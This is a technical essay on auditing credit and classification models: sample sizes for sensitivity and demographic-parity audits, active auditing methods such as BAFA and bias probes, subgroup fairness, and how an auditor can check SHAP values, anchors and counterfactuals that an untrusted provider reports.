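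Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve the problem by including the missing combinations. They prove that a feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point of this extended set exactly when the model doesn't depend on the feature there. In the example, the district's value is 0.25 for both missing combinations, which reveals that the lender's model depends on the district. To get such combinations from a dataset, the auditor shuffles each column separately, which may put one person's income beside another's postcode.

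A bound also covers SHAP values that are small but not zero. If a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and one feature's average absolute SHAP value over the shuffled population is at most ε, then some function that ignores that feature matches the model with an average squared error below d²ε. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, with an extra error term for the limited sample. It doesn't require KernelSHAP to be close to the true SHAP values.

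An auditor can use this bound to certify low feature sensitivity, but only with a very large sample. Suppose the SHAP values explain the decision itself, coded as 1 for granted and 0 for refused. A function that ignores postcodes gives the same output to both applicants in a responsive pair, so its squared errors on the two add up to at least 0.5. If the auditor draws applicants from the shuffled population and redraws their postcodes at random, the share of responsive pairs is therefore below 4d²ε. To bring this under 1% for a model with 20 features, ε must be no more than about 0.000006. Even if every sampled SHAP value were exactly zero, the auditor would need about 480,000 of them to be 95% confident that the average is this low. With random pairs, the auditor can establish the same limit using 598 label queries. A tighter bound might narrow the gap, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues,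 who aimed to make a common practice sound, say that better methods exist for eliminating features.

### Does an attribution rule anything out?

Günther and colleagues extend the criticism beyond complete and linear methods. They ask whether an auditor learns anything about the model from an explanation beyond what the prediction already reveals. The auditor starts with a class of possible models and keeps those that fit both the prediction and the explanation. The explanation is informative if this set has lower Rademacher complexity than the set of all models that fit the prediction, meaning that its models are, as a group, less able to fit random labels on randomly drawn inputs.

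By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its values for an applicant depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep tree can fit any finite set of other points with tiny leaves that avoid those inputs, so the explanation doesn't restrict what the tree does elsewhere. If the auditor knows that the tree's depth is limited, SHAP becomes informative because the number of leaves is limited too. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if both the slope and its rate of change have known limits. If the slope has a known limit, a provider can also make a gradient informative by attesting that the explanation is stable throughout a region around the applicant.

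Exact nearest counterfactuals and anchors with perfect precision remain informative even for very large model classes, because each determines the model's decision throughout a region. A counterfactual that can be any input with the other decision does not determine the decision beyond that input.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing unless the provider also asserts that the model is simple or the explanation locally stable. They add that collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative. This is too strong if it means that such answers can't support an audit. A counterfactual that isn't the nearest amounts to one extra label, and by the same reasoning a single label is uninformative about deep trees. Yet the random-pair test can bound a deep tree's feature sensitivity. Many trees that would fail the audit fit the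 same answers, but the guarantee still holds because the pairs are drawn at random after the provider has fixed the model.

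## What does a group-fairness audit need?

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. It depends on the model's labels, each person's group, and who is in the population. An auditor therefore needs access to the model and a representative sample of people whose group membership is known.

Suppose a lender grants credit to anyone with an income of at least 2. In one city, 60% of group A and 45% of group B earn that much, so the gap in approval rates is 15 percentage points. In another city, half of each group does, so the gap is zero. The model is the same in both cities, so even an auditor with a complete copy of it couldn't calculate the gap without knowing who applies. Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that the model's decisions on very rare cases have little effect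 on the gap.

This lender never reads anyone's group, so its sensitivity to group membership is zero even in the city with a 15-point gap. Invented applicants are useful for testing sensitivity, but they don't help measure the parity gap, which depends on how common each kind of applicant is. If the lender doesn't record the protected characteristic, the auditor also has to get it from another source.

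### The size of the sample

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works for any model. If the auditor draws n people at random from a group, the chance that the sample's approval rate is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

To measure the gap within 0.05 at 95% confidence, the auditor can estimate each group's rate within 0.025 and allow each estimate a 2.5% chance of a larger error. This requires 2e^(−2n·0.025²) ≤ 0.025, which gives n = 3,506 people per group, or 7,012 label queries in total.

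That calculation allows for the unlikely case in which both estimates are off by the full 0.025 in opposite directions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two rates gives a bound of 2e^(−nt²), so 1,476 people per group are enough. The usual normal approximation gives about 770, but it isn't a proven bound.

If a regulator permits a gap of 0.1 and the auditor measures 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.05, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.13, so the auditor can't certify that the lender complies. A tolerance of 0.01 requires 36,889 people per group, because the sample size grows as 1/ε². The random-pair test needed only 299 pairs to rule out a sensitivity above 1%. It needed fewer because it counts an event that never happens if the sensitivity is zero, while the parity gap is a difference between two rates that both vary by chance.

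If group B makes up 5% of applicants, the auditor would have to draw about 29,520 applicants at random to get 1,476 from group B. Sampling each group separately requires fewer applicants, and it is valid because the gap depends only on the rates within the groups. But increasing the sample size doesn't correct for a biased sample. If the lender supplies the cases and leaves out the group B applicants it refused, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but still wrong.

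### Measures that need true outcomes

Some fairness measures also depend on people's outcomes, such as whether they repaid their loans. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) defines equal opportunity by comparing groups' approval rates among people whose true outcome is good. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) studies false positive rates, which for a lender are approval rates among people who would default. Calibration means that, for example, 80% of the people with a predicted repayment probability of 80% do repay, so checking it requires scores as well as outcomes.

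True outcomes are often missing for the people an auditor most needs to know about. A lender, for example, doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even with complete outcomes, the sample has to be larger. If one person in ten would default, the auditor needs about 14,760 people per group to get the 1,476 defaulters required to compare false positive rates within 0.05.

### Choosing whom to query

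An active auditor can use fewer queries by choosing whom to ask about. Suppose it has a representative pool of 1,476 people from each group and knows that the lender approves everyone above some income threshold. It can sort the 2,952 people by income and find the threshold by bisection. This takes at most twelve labels instead of 2,952 and determines everyone's decision, so the auditor knows the gap in the pool exactly and the population's gap to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. It still needs a pool of the same size.

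The auditor may be able to stop before finding the exact threshold. Suppose it learns from the first answers that the threshold is between 2 and 3. At a threshold of 2, the lender would approve 60% of group A and 45% of group B, a gap of 15 points. At 3, it would approve 40% and 30%, a gap of 10 points. If the gap is between 10 and 15 points for every threshold in between, the auditor can report a gap of 12.5 points with an error of at most 2.5 points.

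*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to text classifiers, whose form the auditor doesn't know. Its method, BAFA, uses scores rather than labels and requires everyone's true outcome and group. It measures the difference between two groups' AUC, not demographic parity. A group's AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

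BAFA uses small language models as stand-ins for the audited model. In each round, it trains one stand-in to maximize the AUC difference and another to minimize it, keeping both close to the scores received so far. The two resulting AUC differences are the ends of an interval. BAFA then queries the cases on which the two stand-ins disagree most, since the answers should rule out at least one of them. It stops when half the interval's width is within the allowed error, and reports the midpoint.

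Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on about 50,000 online comments and about 50,000 short biographies. For the comments, they trained a biased hate-speech classifier with a known AUC difference of about 0.14. For the biographies, they audited OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations. The difference between men and women was between 0.02 and 0.045. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error over 20 runs below each limit. The middle method uses the same stand-ins but doesn't choose its queries, and stratified sampling uses neither technique.

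| Data | Error limit | BAFA | Stand-ins only | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| Comments | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

At the stricter limit, most of the reduction in queries comes from the stand-ins. On the comments, they reduced the number about thirteenfold, and choosing the queries reduced it about threefold more. The total reduction is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

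A real auditor doesn't know the true difference, so it can't tell when its error falls below 0.02 and has to rely on BAFA's interval. The interval contained the true value in 95.4% of rounds on the comments but only 33.3% on the biographies. On average, the true value was about 0.01 outside the interval, which is a lot when the difference itself may be only 0.02. One likely reason is that the small stand-ins can't imitate GPT-4.1-mini well enough. Hartmann and colleagues say that when a stand-in differs this much from the model it imitates, the interval is only a practical guide to the uncertainty. BAFA can produce a good estimate from few queries, but it doesn't certify the result.

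### Several groups at once

With more than two groups, an auditor may want to know the largest gap between any two of them. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of 2,999 people per group for an error of at most 0.05 on every pair, or about 30,000 queries in total. Ajarra and Basu call this approach direct estimation and show that the number of queries grows roughly as k/ε² for k groups and error ε.

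In their alternative, the auditor submits one person from each group and receives only the differences between their labels. With two groups, the answer is +1 if the lender approves only the first person, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both. The average answer over randomly drawn people is the parity gap. The auditor keeps a list of the difference functions that fit the answers so far and submits a new set of people only if functions on the list give different values for it. Ajarra and Basu call the function the auditor learns a bias probe.

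The number of queries depends on two measures of the class of possible models. The Daniely-Shwartz dimension, D, extends the VC dimension to questions with more than two possible answers. The star number, S, is the size of the largest set of queries where, for each query, some model differs from a reference model on that query and agrees with it on the rest of the set. The auditor may have to make every query in the set to rule out all these models, as in the earlier example of a million models that each use the postcode for a different pair.

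Let ε be the share of queries that the learned probe may get wrong. For a fixed, small probability of failure, any auditor needs on the order of max{D, min(S, 1/ε)} queries. If ε is below about 1/S, the proposed algorithm needs at most on the order of S·log(eD/(εS)) queries, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Ignoring constants, this upper bound is about 100 queries, or 400 people, for four groups with D = 10, S = 20 and ε = 0.01, compared with 40,000 people for direct estimation. One wrong answer can change a difference by at most 2, so the estimated gap is off by at most 2ε, plus sampling error.

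The paper also claims that S is never larger than D, but its proof shows the reverse, that D is never larger than S. Even when S is infinite, the paper's upper bound shows that an auditor can learn the probe with on the order of D/ε queries if D is finite. The paper is therefore wrong to say that learning requires a finite S.

Choosing which real cases to ask about doesn't always reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose all the applicants in the pool lie on a circle when plotted by income and debt. A linear model can refuse any one of them and approve all the others, so an auditor who wants to learn the model exactly may have to ask about every applicant. The circle can hold any number of applicants, so linear models have an infinite star number even with two features. The earlier method for linear models avoided this problem because its auditor could submit any input.

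Ajarra and Basu argue that returning differences protects the provider's model from copying. This protection is limited because any nonzero difference reveals the labels of everyone in the query. A difference of +1, for example, means the lender approved the first person and refused the second, and the other differences then give the remaining labels. The labels stay hidden only when they are all the same. The paper also proves that finding a small set of queries that would identify any model in a given list is NP-complete, but this worst-case result doesn't show that a particular lender's model is hard to copy.

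On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the method estimated the parity gap of a linear model with an error of 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier active method by Yan and Zhang. This difference hardly matters for an audit of a population, because even with 3,000 people per group, Hoeffding's inequality allows a sampling error of up to 0.035 at 95% confidence.

### Unfair subgroups

A model can have no parity gap between groups and still treat their subgroups very differently. Kearns and colleagues give the example of a population divided evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women or white men. Changing anyone's race alone reverses the model's decision, so its sensitivity to race is 100% while its parity gap by race is zero.

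To measure unfairness to a subgroup, Kearns and colleagues multiply the subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. For black women, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The weighting makes estimation possible, but the result can be small even when a small subgroup is treated very unfairly. If a model approves half the population and nobody from a subgroup that makes up 1% of it, the violation is only 0.005.

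With 20 yes-or-no protected attributes, the auditor can form about a million subgroups by choosing which attributes a person must have. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of 738 people is enough to estimate, within 0.05 and with 95% confidence, what share of the population is both in a given subgroup and approved. About 3,511 people are enough to estimate this share for all million subgroups at once, with the same margin and confidence, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups.

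The difficulty is computational. A computer can check a million subgroups one by one, but not the roughly 10¹⁸ that 60 attributes define. The auditor therefore needs an algorithm that finds an unfair subgroup without checking them all. Kearns and colleagues prove that this task is equivalent to a known learning problem, finding a rule that predicts labels better than guessing even if no available rule is perfect. In an audit, the labels are the model's decisions, and the rule predicts them from protected attributes alone.

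Suppose the model approves half the population. If some subgroup has a violation of γ, predicting decisions from membership in that subgroup is correct at least ½ + γ of the time. In the example, predicting "refused" for black women and "approved" for everyone else is correct for 75% of people. Conversely, if a rule predicts decisions correctly ½ + γ of the time, either the people it selects or the people it leaves out have a violation of at least γ/2.

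Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations for which no algorithm can solve this learning problem in polynomial time. This is true even for subgroups defined by a simple list of attributes, such as "black, female and disabled". Collecting more labels from the same population doesn't remove the difficulty.

These are worst cases, and ordinary learning methods often find good rules in practice. In 2017, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for unfair subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. An auditor can use a fresh sample to confirm a violation that such a search finds, but a search that finds none may have missed one. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that common fairness algorithms often satisfy the constraints for the main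 groups while substantially violating them for combinations of those groups.

The auditor also has to decide in advance which subgroups to check. Any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of exactly the people it got wrong, so a search that allows such groups will always find a violation.

### Comparing explanations between groups

None of these audits needs explanations from the provider. Mougan and colleagues argue that explanations can reveal unequal treatment that demographic parity misses. They say that a model treats two groups equally if its SHAP values have the same distribution in both. To test this, they train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from their SHAP values. If the distributions match, the inspector can do no better than chance, an AUC of 0.5.

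Equal treatment in this sense implies demographic parity. A person's score is the average score plus the sum of their SHAP values, so if the SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups, the scores do too. The reverse isn't true, because differences in the SHAP values can cancel out in the sum. Mougan and colleagues give an example of this, and a simpler one involves a lender.

Suppose the lender's score is income plus savings. Everyone in group A has an income of 3 and savings of 1, everyone in group B has an income of 1 and savings of 3, and the groups are the same size. Everyone scores 4, so the groups have the same approval rate at any threshold. But the SHAP values for income and savings are +1 and −1 in group A, and −1 and +1 in group B. The inspector can identify everyone's group from these values, so the lender fails the test.

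The test has therefore found a different property, not a parity gap that the labels missed. This lender adds up everyone's money by the same formula, and the test detects that the two groups hold their money in different forms. A regulator could decide that this difference matters, but would need a reason to call it discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the same definition and also presents it as a more faithful measure of equal treatment than demographic parity.

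The experiments don't compare explanations with labels either. Mougan and colleagues define demographic parity as equal distributions of the model's output, which for classifiers is the predicted probability, so both of their inspectors depend on these scores. An auditor who sees scores and has a representative sample can also calculate SHAP values without the provider's help, by evaluating the model on mixtures of different people's features.

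The 2023 experiments do show an advantage of comparing SHAP values over comparing the groups' inputs. In one simulation, the groups differed in a feature that had no effect on the outcome the model was trained to predict. The results of an inspector given the inputs indicated unfairness, while one given SHAP values stayed near an AUC of 0.5, because SHAP values are close to zero for a feature the model hardly uses. On US census data, the SHAP inspector distinguished racial groups better than an inspector given only predictions. But the SHAP inspector had several numbers per person and the other had one, so the better result isn't evidence of more discrimination.

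An AUC of 0.5 doesn't certify equal treatment, because the inspector may be too simple to detect the difference. Suppose a feature's SHAP value is always 0 in group A and is −1 or +1 equally often in group B. The distributions differ, but logistic regression, which Mougan and colleagues use, can only rank people by this value in ascending or descending order, and both rankings have an AUC of 0.5.

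Checking only the SHAP value of the protected characteristic isn't enough. If a lender doesn't use race as an input, the usual SHAP value of race is zero, even when income differences cause approval rates to differ widely between racial groups.

SHAP values can still help an auditor break down a gap it has measured. If they explain the decision itself, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the differences between the groups' average SHAP values for each feature add up to the parity gap. A gap of 15 points might consist of 12 from income and 3 from debt. Removing income from the model would not necessarily reduce the gap by 12 points, because attributions don't generally show how a model responds to change.

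### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw it, the auditor sets that feature to the same value for everyone in a sample, leaves the other features unchanged, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values. The auditor can do this with its own queries, so it doesn't have to trust the provider's explanations.

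The average can hide effects that go in opposite directions. In the example by Kearns and colleagues, the classifier approves only the men if the auditor sets everyone's race to black, and only the women if the auditor sets it to white. Each group is half the population, so the plot for race is flat at 50%, although race affects every decision. Separate plots for men and women would reveal the effect, as would an individual conditional expectation plot, which has one line per person.

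*Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) describes several such failures. A partial dependence plot covers only the features that the model receives, so a hiring model that uses experience but not gender has no plot for gender. The plot for experience may look harmless even if past discrimination left women with less experience. An auditor who knew each applicant's gender could still detect a parity gap from the labels.

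An unrepresentative sample can also mislead an auditor. Hansen and Loftus simulated 2,000 job seekers. In one gender group 63% applied for a job, compared with 23% in the other, and the chance of applying also depended on age. A model trained only on the applicants could therefore produce a different plot for experience than a model trained on all job seekers. An auditor who sees only the first plot cannot tell from it who is missing from the data.

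Hansen and Loftus's examples show that a flat or harmless-looking plot isn't evidence of fairness. They also question whether any explanation method that uses only inputs and outputs is valid in a black-box audit, but their examples don't support such a broad conclusion. An auditor can measure the parity gap from labels without a plot. A sample that leaves out people who never applied can still give the correct gap among applicants, but it can't show whether the process was fair to everyone looking for a job.

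## Can an auditor check explanations from a provider it does not trust?

Suppose every label from the provider is true but any of its explanations may be false. Lying about explanations is safer for the provider than lying about labels, because nobody outside has the true explanations to compare with the provider's.

### One explanation

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the provider to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but tells them it was because of their shoes. A person turned away can check that they are wearing those shoes and that the bouncer refused them. But the explanation is true only if he refuses everyone in such shoes, and they can't check that.

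Le Merrer and Trédan divide a model's features into legitimate ones and protected ones, which the provider doesn't want to mention. They prove that if the provider is willing to lie, one label and one explanation for an applicant can't show whether the model uses a protected feature. There is always a model that ignores protected features and makes the same decision about that applicant, and the provider can explain that model instead of its own.

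Half of all models that ignore postcodes fit the applicant's decision. Reversing every decision of such a model gives another model that ignores postcodes, and exactly one of the two gives the applicant's label. A single counterfactual could settle the question for a linear model only because the provider reported it honestly.

More queries help because a model that uses protected features always has what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, a responsive pair in which any of the protected features may differ. Without such a pair, the legitimate features alone would determine every label, and the model would be ignoring the protected ones. An auditor who could submit every possible input would therefore always find a pair if the model used protected features.

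An incoherent pair doesn't always prove that the provider invented its explanations, although Le Merrer and Trédan treat it as proof. Suppose the example lender operates only in districts 0 and 1, and tells an applicant, "We refuse everyone with an income of at most 1 and a debt of at least 1." This is true in both districts, even though postcode decides the outcome for some people with higher incomes. To refute an explanation, the auditor needs someone who meets its conditions but gets the other decision. If the lender had said "income below 2 and debt at least 1", one query would be enough, because an applicant with income 1.9, debt 1 and postcode 1 gets the loan.

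In 2019, Le Merrer and Trédan measured how common incoherent pairs are in neural networks trained on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers with 24 features. They trained 30 networks to predict credit risk, with an average accuracy of 77%. The protected features were employment, sex and status, age, and whether the customer was a foreigner. For each of 50 customers held back from training, they replaced the protected features with those of each of the other 49 and checked whether the label changed.

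On average, 4.25% of these pairs were responsive. Swapping one feature at a time gave shares from 0.27% for sex and status to 2.27% for being a foreigner. In a separate test, giving one protected feature a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100, changed the label 8.09% of the time. Invented applicants may therefore reveal more than realistic ones, although a provider might recognise them as fake.

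If 4.25% of pairs are responsive, an auditor has a 99% chance of finding one within 107 random pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan give the number as 160, which is correct for a 99.9% chance. The rate varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points. For a network one standard deviation below the average, the auditor would need 409 pairs to have a 99% chance.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that this kind of deception is hard to detect, which is true for a customer with a single decision. They also point out that a provider can block anyone who sends many queries. But an auditor with a right to query can easily query a few hundred pairs, and doesn't need any explanations to do so.

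### Comparing explanations with random cases

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether an auditor can tell if explanations match the model. In their framework, an explanation consists of a region and a simple classifier for that region. Its local loss is the share of cases in the region where the classifier and the model disagree. An anchor's local loss is one minus its precision.

The explainability loss measures all the explanations together. It is the share of people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold the auditor picks. If γ is 0.1 and the explainability loss is 0.2, a fifth of people received an explanation that is wrong for at least a tenth of the cases it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this measure to the average local loss because an average of 5% could mean that every explanation is wrong for 5% of the cases it covers, or that one in twenty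 is completely wrong and the rest are perfect.

A low loss is necessary for a trustworthy explanation but not sufficient. If the region contains only the applicant, the local loss is zero and the explanation reveals nothing beyond the label, so the size of the regions matters too. An explanation's local mass is the share of the population in its region, and the locality, λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation the provider gives.

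The auditor receives n random cases with their labels and explanations, and estimates the explainability loss. The estimate has two tolerances, ε₁ for the threshold γ and ε₂ for the share of people. With γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, the estimate may be at most 0.05 below the share of explanations with a local loss of 11% or more, and at most 0.05 above the share with a local loss of 9% or more.

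The auditor can test an explanation only with cases that fall inside its region. If an anchor covers one applicant in 1,000 and the auditor has 500 cases, it expects half a case inside. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg turn this into a lower bound. Let ε be the larger of the two tolerances. For any auditor and almost any population, there is a model and a set of anchors with locality λ for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 if the auditor has no more than

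c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases, where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small tolerances, the bound grows roughly as 1/λ.

The proof must cover an auditor who combines weak evidence from many regions, each with only a case or two. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which the auditor learns nothing from a region before seeing on the order of 1/ε cases from it. The exponent is slightly below 1 because, among a great many regions, a few reach that number early by chance.

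They also give an auditor that nearly matches the bound. It splits its cases into two halves and uses the second half to test the explanations in the first. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases. The second term is usually the larger. The auditor has to measure a local loss near γ to within about γε₁, which takes on the order of 1/(γε₁)² cases inside the region, and each random case falls inside with probability λ. With γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.1, that is 10,000 cases per region. If the smallest region covers 1% of the population, the auditor needs about a million cases in total.

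The regions may have to be far smaller than that. In an example by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three concentric spheres with radii just below 1, exactly 1 and just above 1. The model gives one label to the middle sphere and the other label to the inner and outer ones. Each explanation is a ball and a linear classifier that applies inside it. For a point on the outer sphere, a large ball contains pieces of the spheres that curve too much for a flat boundary to separate, so the classifier disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the data in the ball. A small enough ball avoids this, but it contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features.

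With 20 features, an accurate explanation therefore covers at most 3⁻¹⁹ of the data, or about one case in 1.16 billion. An auditor would need over a billion random cases to expect even one more that the explanation covers. With 22 features, it would need over 10 billion, more than the number of people alive.

The proven minimum is much lower than these figures. For anchors with a locality of 3⁻¹⁹ and tolerances of 0.01, the constants in the proof rule out only auditors who have at most about 84,000 cases. The spheres are also an artificial population. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of image classifiers are similarly local, since a map of the important pixels in one photograph hardly applies to any other. They accept that anchors can be large enough to audit for tabular data with few features.

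### People who each hold one explanation

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool the decisions and explanations they receive can never guarantee that the explanations are trustworthy. Finding a false explanation can be much easier, because they can check each explanation against other users' cases.

Suppose 100 random applicants pool their anchors. Each anchor covers 1% of the population, and the provider claims it has perfect precision, but it is wrong for 10% of the people it covers. Comparing each applicant's anchor with the other 99 applicants' decisions gives 9,900 comparisons. In about 99 of these, the anchor covers the other applicant, and in about ten of those, the decision contradicts the anchor. If each anchor covered only one person in a million, the expected number of contradictions would be 0.001, and the group would almost certainly find none.

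In the European Union, some people have a legal right to such an explanation, but those who use it are unlikely to be a random sample. The AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision from the organisation that used the system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems that significantly affect a person in a way they consider adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Few of these people would be approved applicants, and only an approved applicant can contradict a false reason for a refusal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules classifying these systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and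 the General Data Protection Regulation already covers some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case in which a phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a description of the procedure "actually applied". One person can't verify such a description alone, but the court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court.

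### Sampling inside an anchor

The lower bound of roughly 1/λ applies to a passive auditor, who has to wait for random cases to fall inside a region. An active auditor can submit applicants from inside the region, so the region's share of the population doesn't limit how many labels the auditor can collect there. Being able to choose inputs is enough to check a single anchor, although Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that an auditor needs more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data.

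Yadav and colleagues describe a check in which the auditor draws random cases from inside the anchor, submits them, and compares the share that get the original label with the precision the provider claimed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of cases needed to measure the precision to within Δ grows as 1/Δ². For Δ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 18,444 cases.

With the random-pair test, the auditor could directly rule out a feature sensitivity above 1% using 299 pairs, or 598 queries. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors to ignore the anchors and test the labels if they suspect the provider of lying. An anchor saves queries by giving the labels of many points at once, but checking it requires querying many of those points.

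These numbers overstate the difference, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a precision near 50%, where a sample varies most. If the true precision is about 95%, the normal approximation gives a sample size of roughly 1,800 cases. A claim that an anchor has perfect precision is even easier to check, because a single exception refutes it. If 299 random cases from the anchor all get the original label, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its precision is above 99%. Unlike the random-pair test, which covers the whole population, this result applies only to the anchor's region.

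To judge the lender's anchors in general, the auditor can spread its queries across them. Suppose every anchor claims perfect precision. The auditor draws 299 applicants at random, gets an anchor for each, and submits one random case from inside each anchor. If no case contradicts its anchor, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the average local loss is below 1%. If so, fewer than a tenth of the anchors are wrong for 10% or more of their region, because otherwise the average would be at least 1%. For γ = 0.1, this shows that the explainability loss is below 0.1, and it takes 598 queries regardless of the locality.

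These checks assume that the auditor can draw cases from the right distribution inside the anchor. If the features are independent and their distributions are known, it can draw each feature separately within the anchor's limits. If it only has records of real people, it needs many more records when the anchor covers a small region. For an anchor that covers one person in 1,000, it would need about 18.4 million records to find 18,444 people inside, although it would need labels only for those 18,444. If it instead spread invented applicants evenly across the anchor, it would measure the anchor's precision for those applicants rather than for the real population.

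The auditor can check an anchor's coverage without querying the provider by drawing random people from the population and counting how many fall inside the box.

### Checking that a counterfactual is the nearest

One query can confirm that a stated counterfactual gets the other decision. To confirm that it is the nearest one, the auditor has to show that every input closer to the applicant gets the original decision.

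Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling points from this ball. If the auditor finds one with the other decision, it has shown that the provider's counterfactual was not the nearest. It can then take that point as the new estimate of the counterfactual, draw a smaller ball that reaches only as far as this point, and continue sampling. They say this may not work well in some cases, and that verifying nearness can be computationally hard for some classes of model. Verifying nearness is the same problem as proving that no small change to an input can change a classifier's decision.

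Suppose the example lender tells the refused applicant at (1, 1, 0) that the nearest successful applicant is at (2, 1, 0), a distance of 1. The true distance is 0.873, and about 1.2% of the points in the ball get the loan, so the auditor needs 86 draws on average to find one. If the lender instead states (1.8, 0.6, 0), which hides the postcode and is only 2.5% farther away than the true counterfactual, a much smaller share of the ball gets the loan, and the auditor needs about 2,300 draws on average.

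The difficulty grows quickly with the number of features. If a linear model has 20 features and the stated counterfactual is again 2.5% too far away, only about one point in 870 trillion contradicts the claim. Failing to find such a point proves little. If 299 random points from the ball all get the original decision, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the ball contradicts the claim. In 20 dimensions, the true counterfactual could still be about half as far away as the stated one, because nearly all of a ball's volume is near its surface.

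An auditor who only wants to know whether the lender uses postcodes can often avoid measuring distances. The stated counterfactual (1.8, 0.6, 0) has a score of 0. If the auditor lowers the postcode to −0.1, which the example allows, the score falls to −0.05 and the lender refuses. The two applicants are a responsive pair, so the lender uses postcodes. If its model is linear, the nearest counterfactual must change the postcode, so the lender's explanation was false.

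The provider can make this harder by returning a point well past the boundary, such as income 3, debt 0 and postcode 0, where the score is 3 and a small change in postcode wouldn't alter the decision. But the applicant and the stated counterfactual do have different labels, so the auditor can use binary search on the line between them to find a point close to the boundary, then change the postcode there. The false counterfactual gives the auditor only one useful label, because any other approved applicant would work as well.

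If changing the postcode near the boundary doesn't affect the decision, the auditor has not shown that the counterfactual is the nearest one or that the model ignores postcodes. The postcode's weight may be too small to change the decision at that distance from the boundary, or the model may use postcodes for other inputs.

### Checking an attribution

SHAP values don't come with a region that the auditor could sample to test them. If the auditor sees scores, it can check that the base value and the attributions add up to the score, but not whether the provider divided the score correctly among the features. The refused applicant's true attributions were −2 for income, 0 for debt and −0.5 for postcode, but a provider could report −2.5, 0 and 0. The total would be the same, and the postcode would appear to play no part.

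To catch false SHAP values, the auditor has to calculate the correct ones from the model's outputs. An exact calculation averages the output over a reference population for every set of features, which means about a million averages for 20 features. The auditor also needs to know which population the provider used. After doing this calculation, the auditor no longer needs the provider's values.

### Choosing among true explanations

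An explanation can pass every check and still mislead, because the provider may have chosen it from many true ones. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. Everyone wants the most useful explanation when developers debug their own model, but a bank that refuses a loan wants an explanation that the customer can't use against it. They found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person using a common type of model trained on the German Credit dataset, so a bank would have many to choose from.

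With SHAP, the provider can choose the reference population. Suppose the example lender compares each applicant only with people from the same district. Everyone in the reference population then has the applicant's postcode, so the attribution for postcode is zero for every applicant. The calculation is correct, but customers can't tell from it that postcode matters. Bordt and colleagues construct a similar case with two groups, in which changing the reference population moves almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

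The parties can remove much of this freedom by agreeing on the method before the audit, as Yadav and colleagues require. The agreement would also have to specify the distance, the reference population and a rule for breaking ties. The provider could still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on a diabetes dataset. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. Such differences are a problem for someone who expects a decision to have one true reason, but not for an auditor of one deployed model, since the two models may really work differently.

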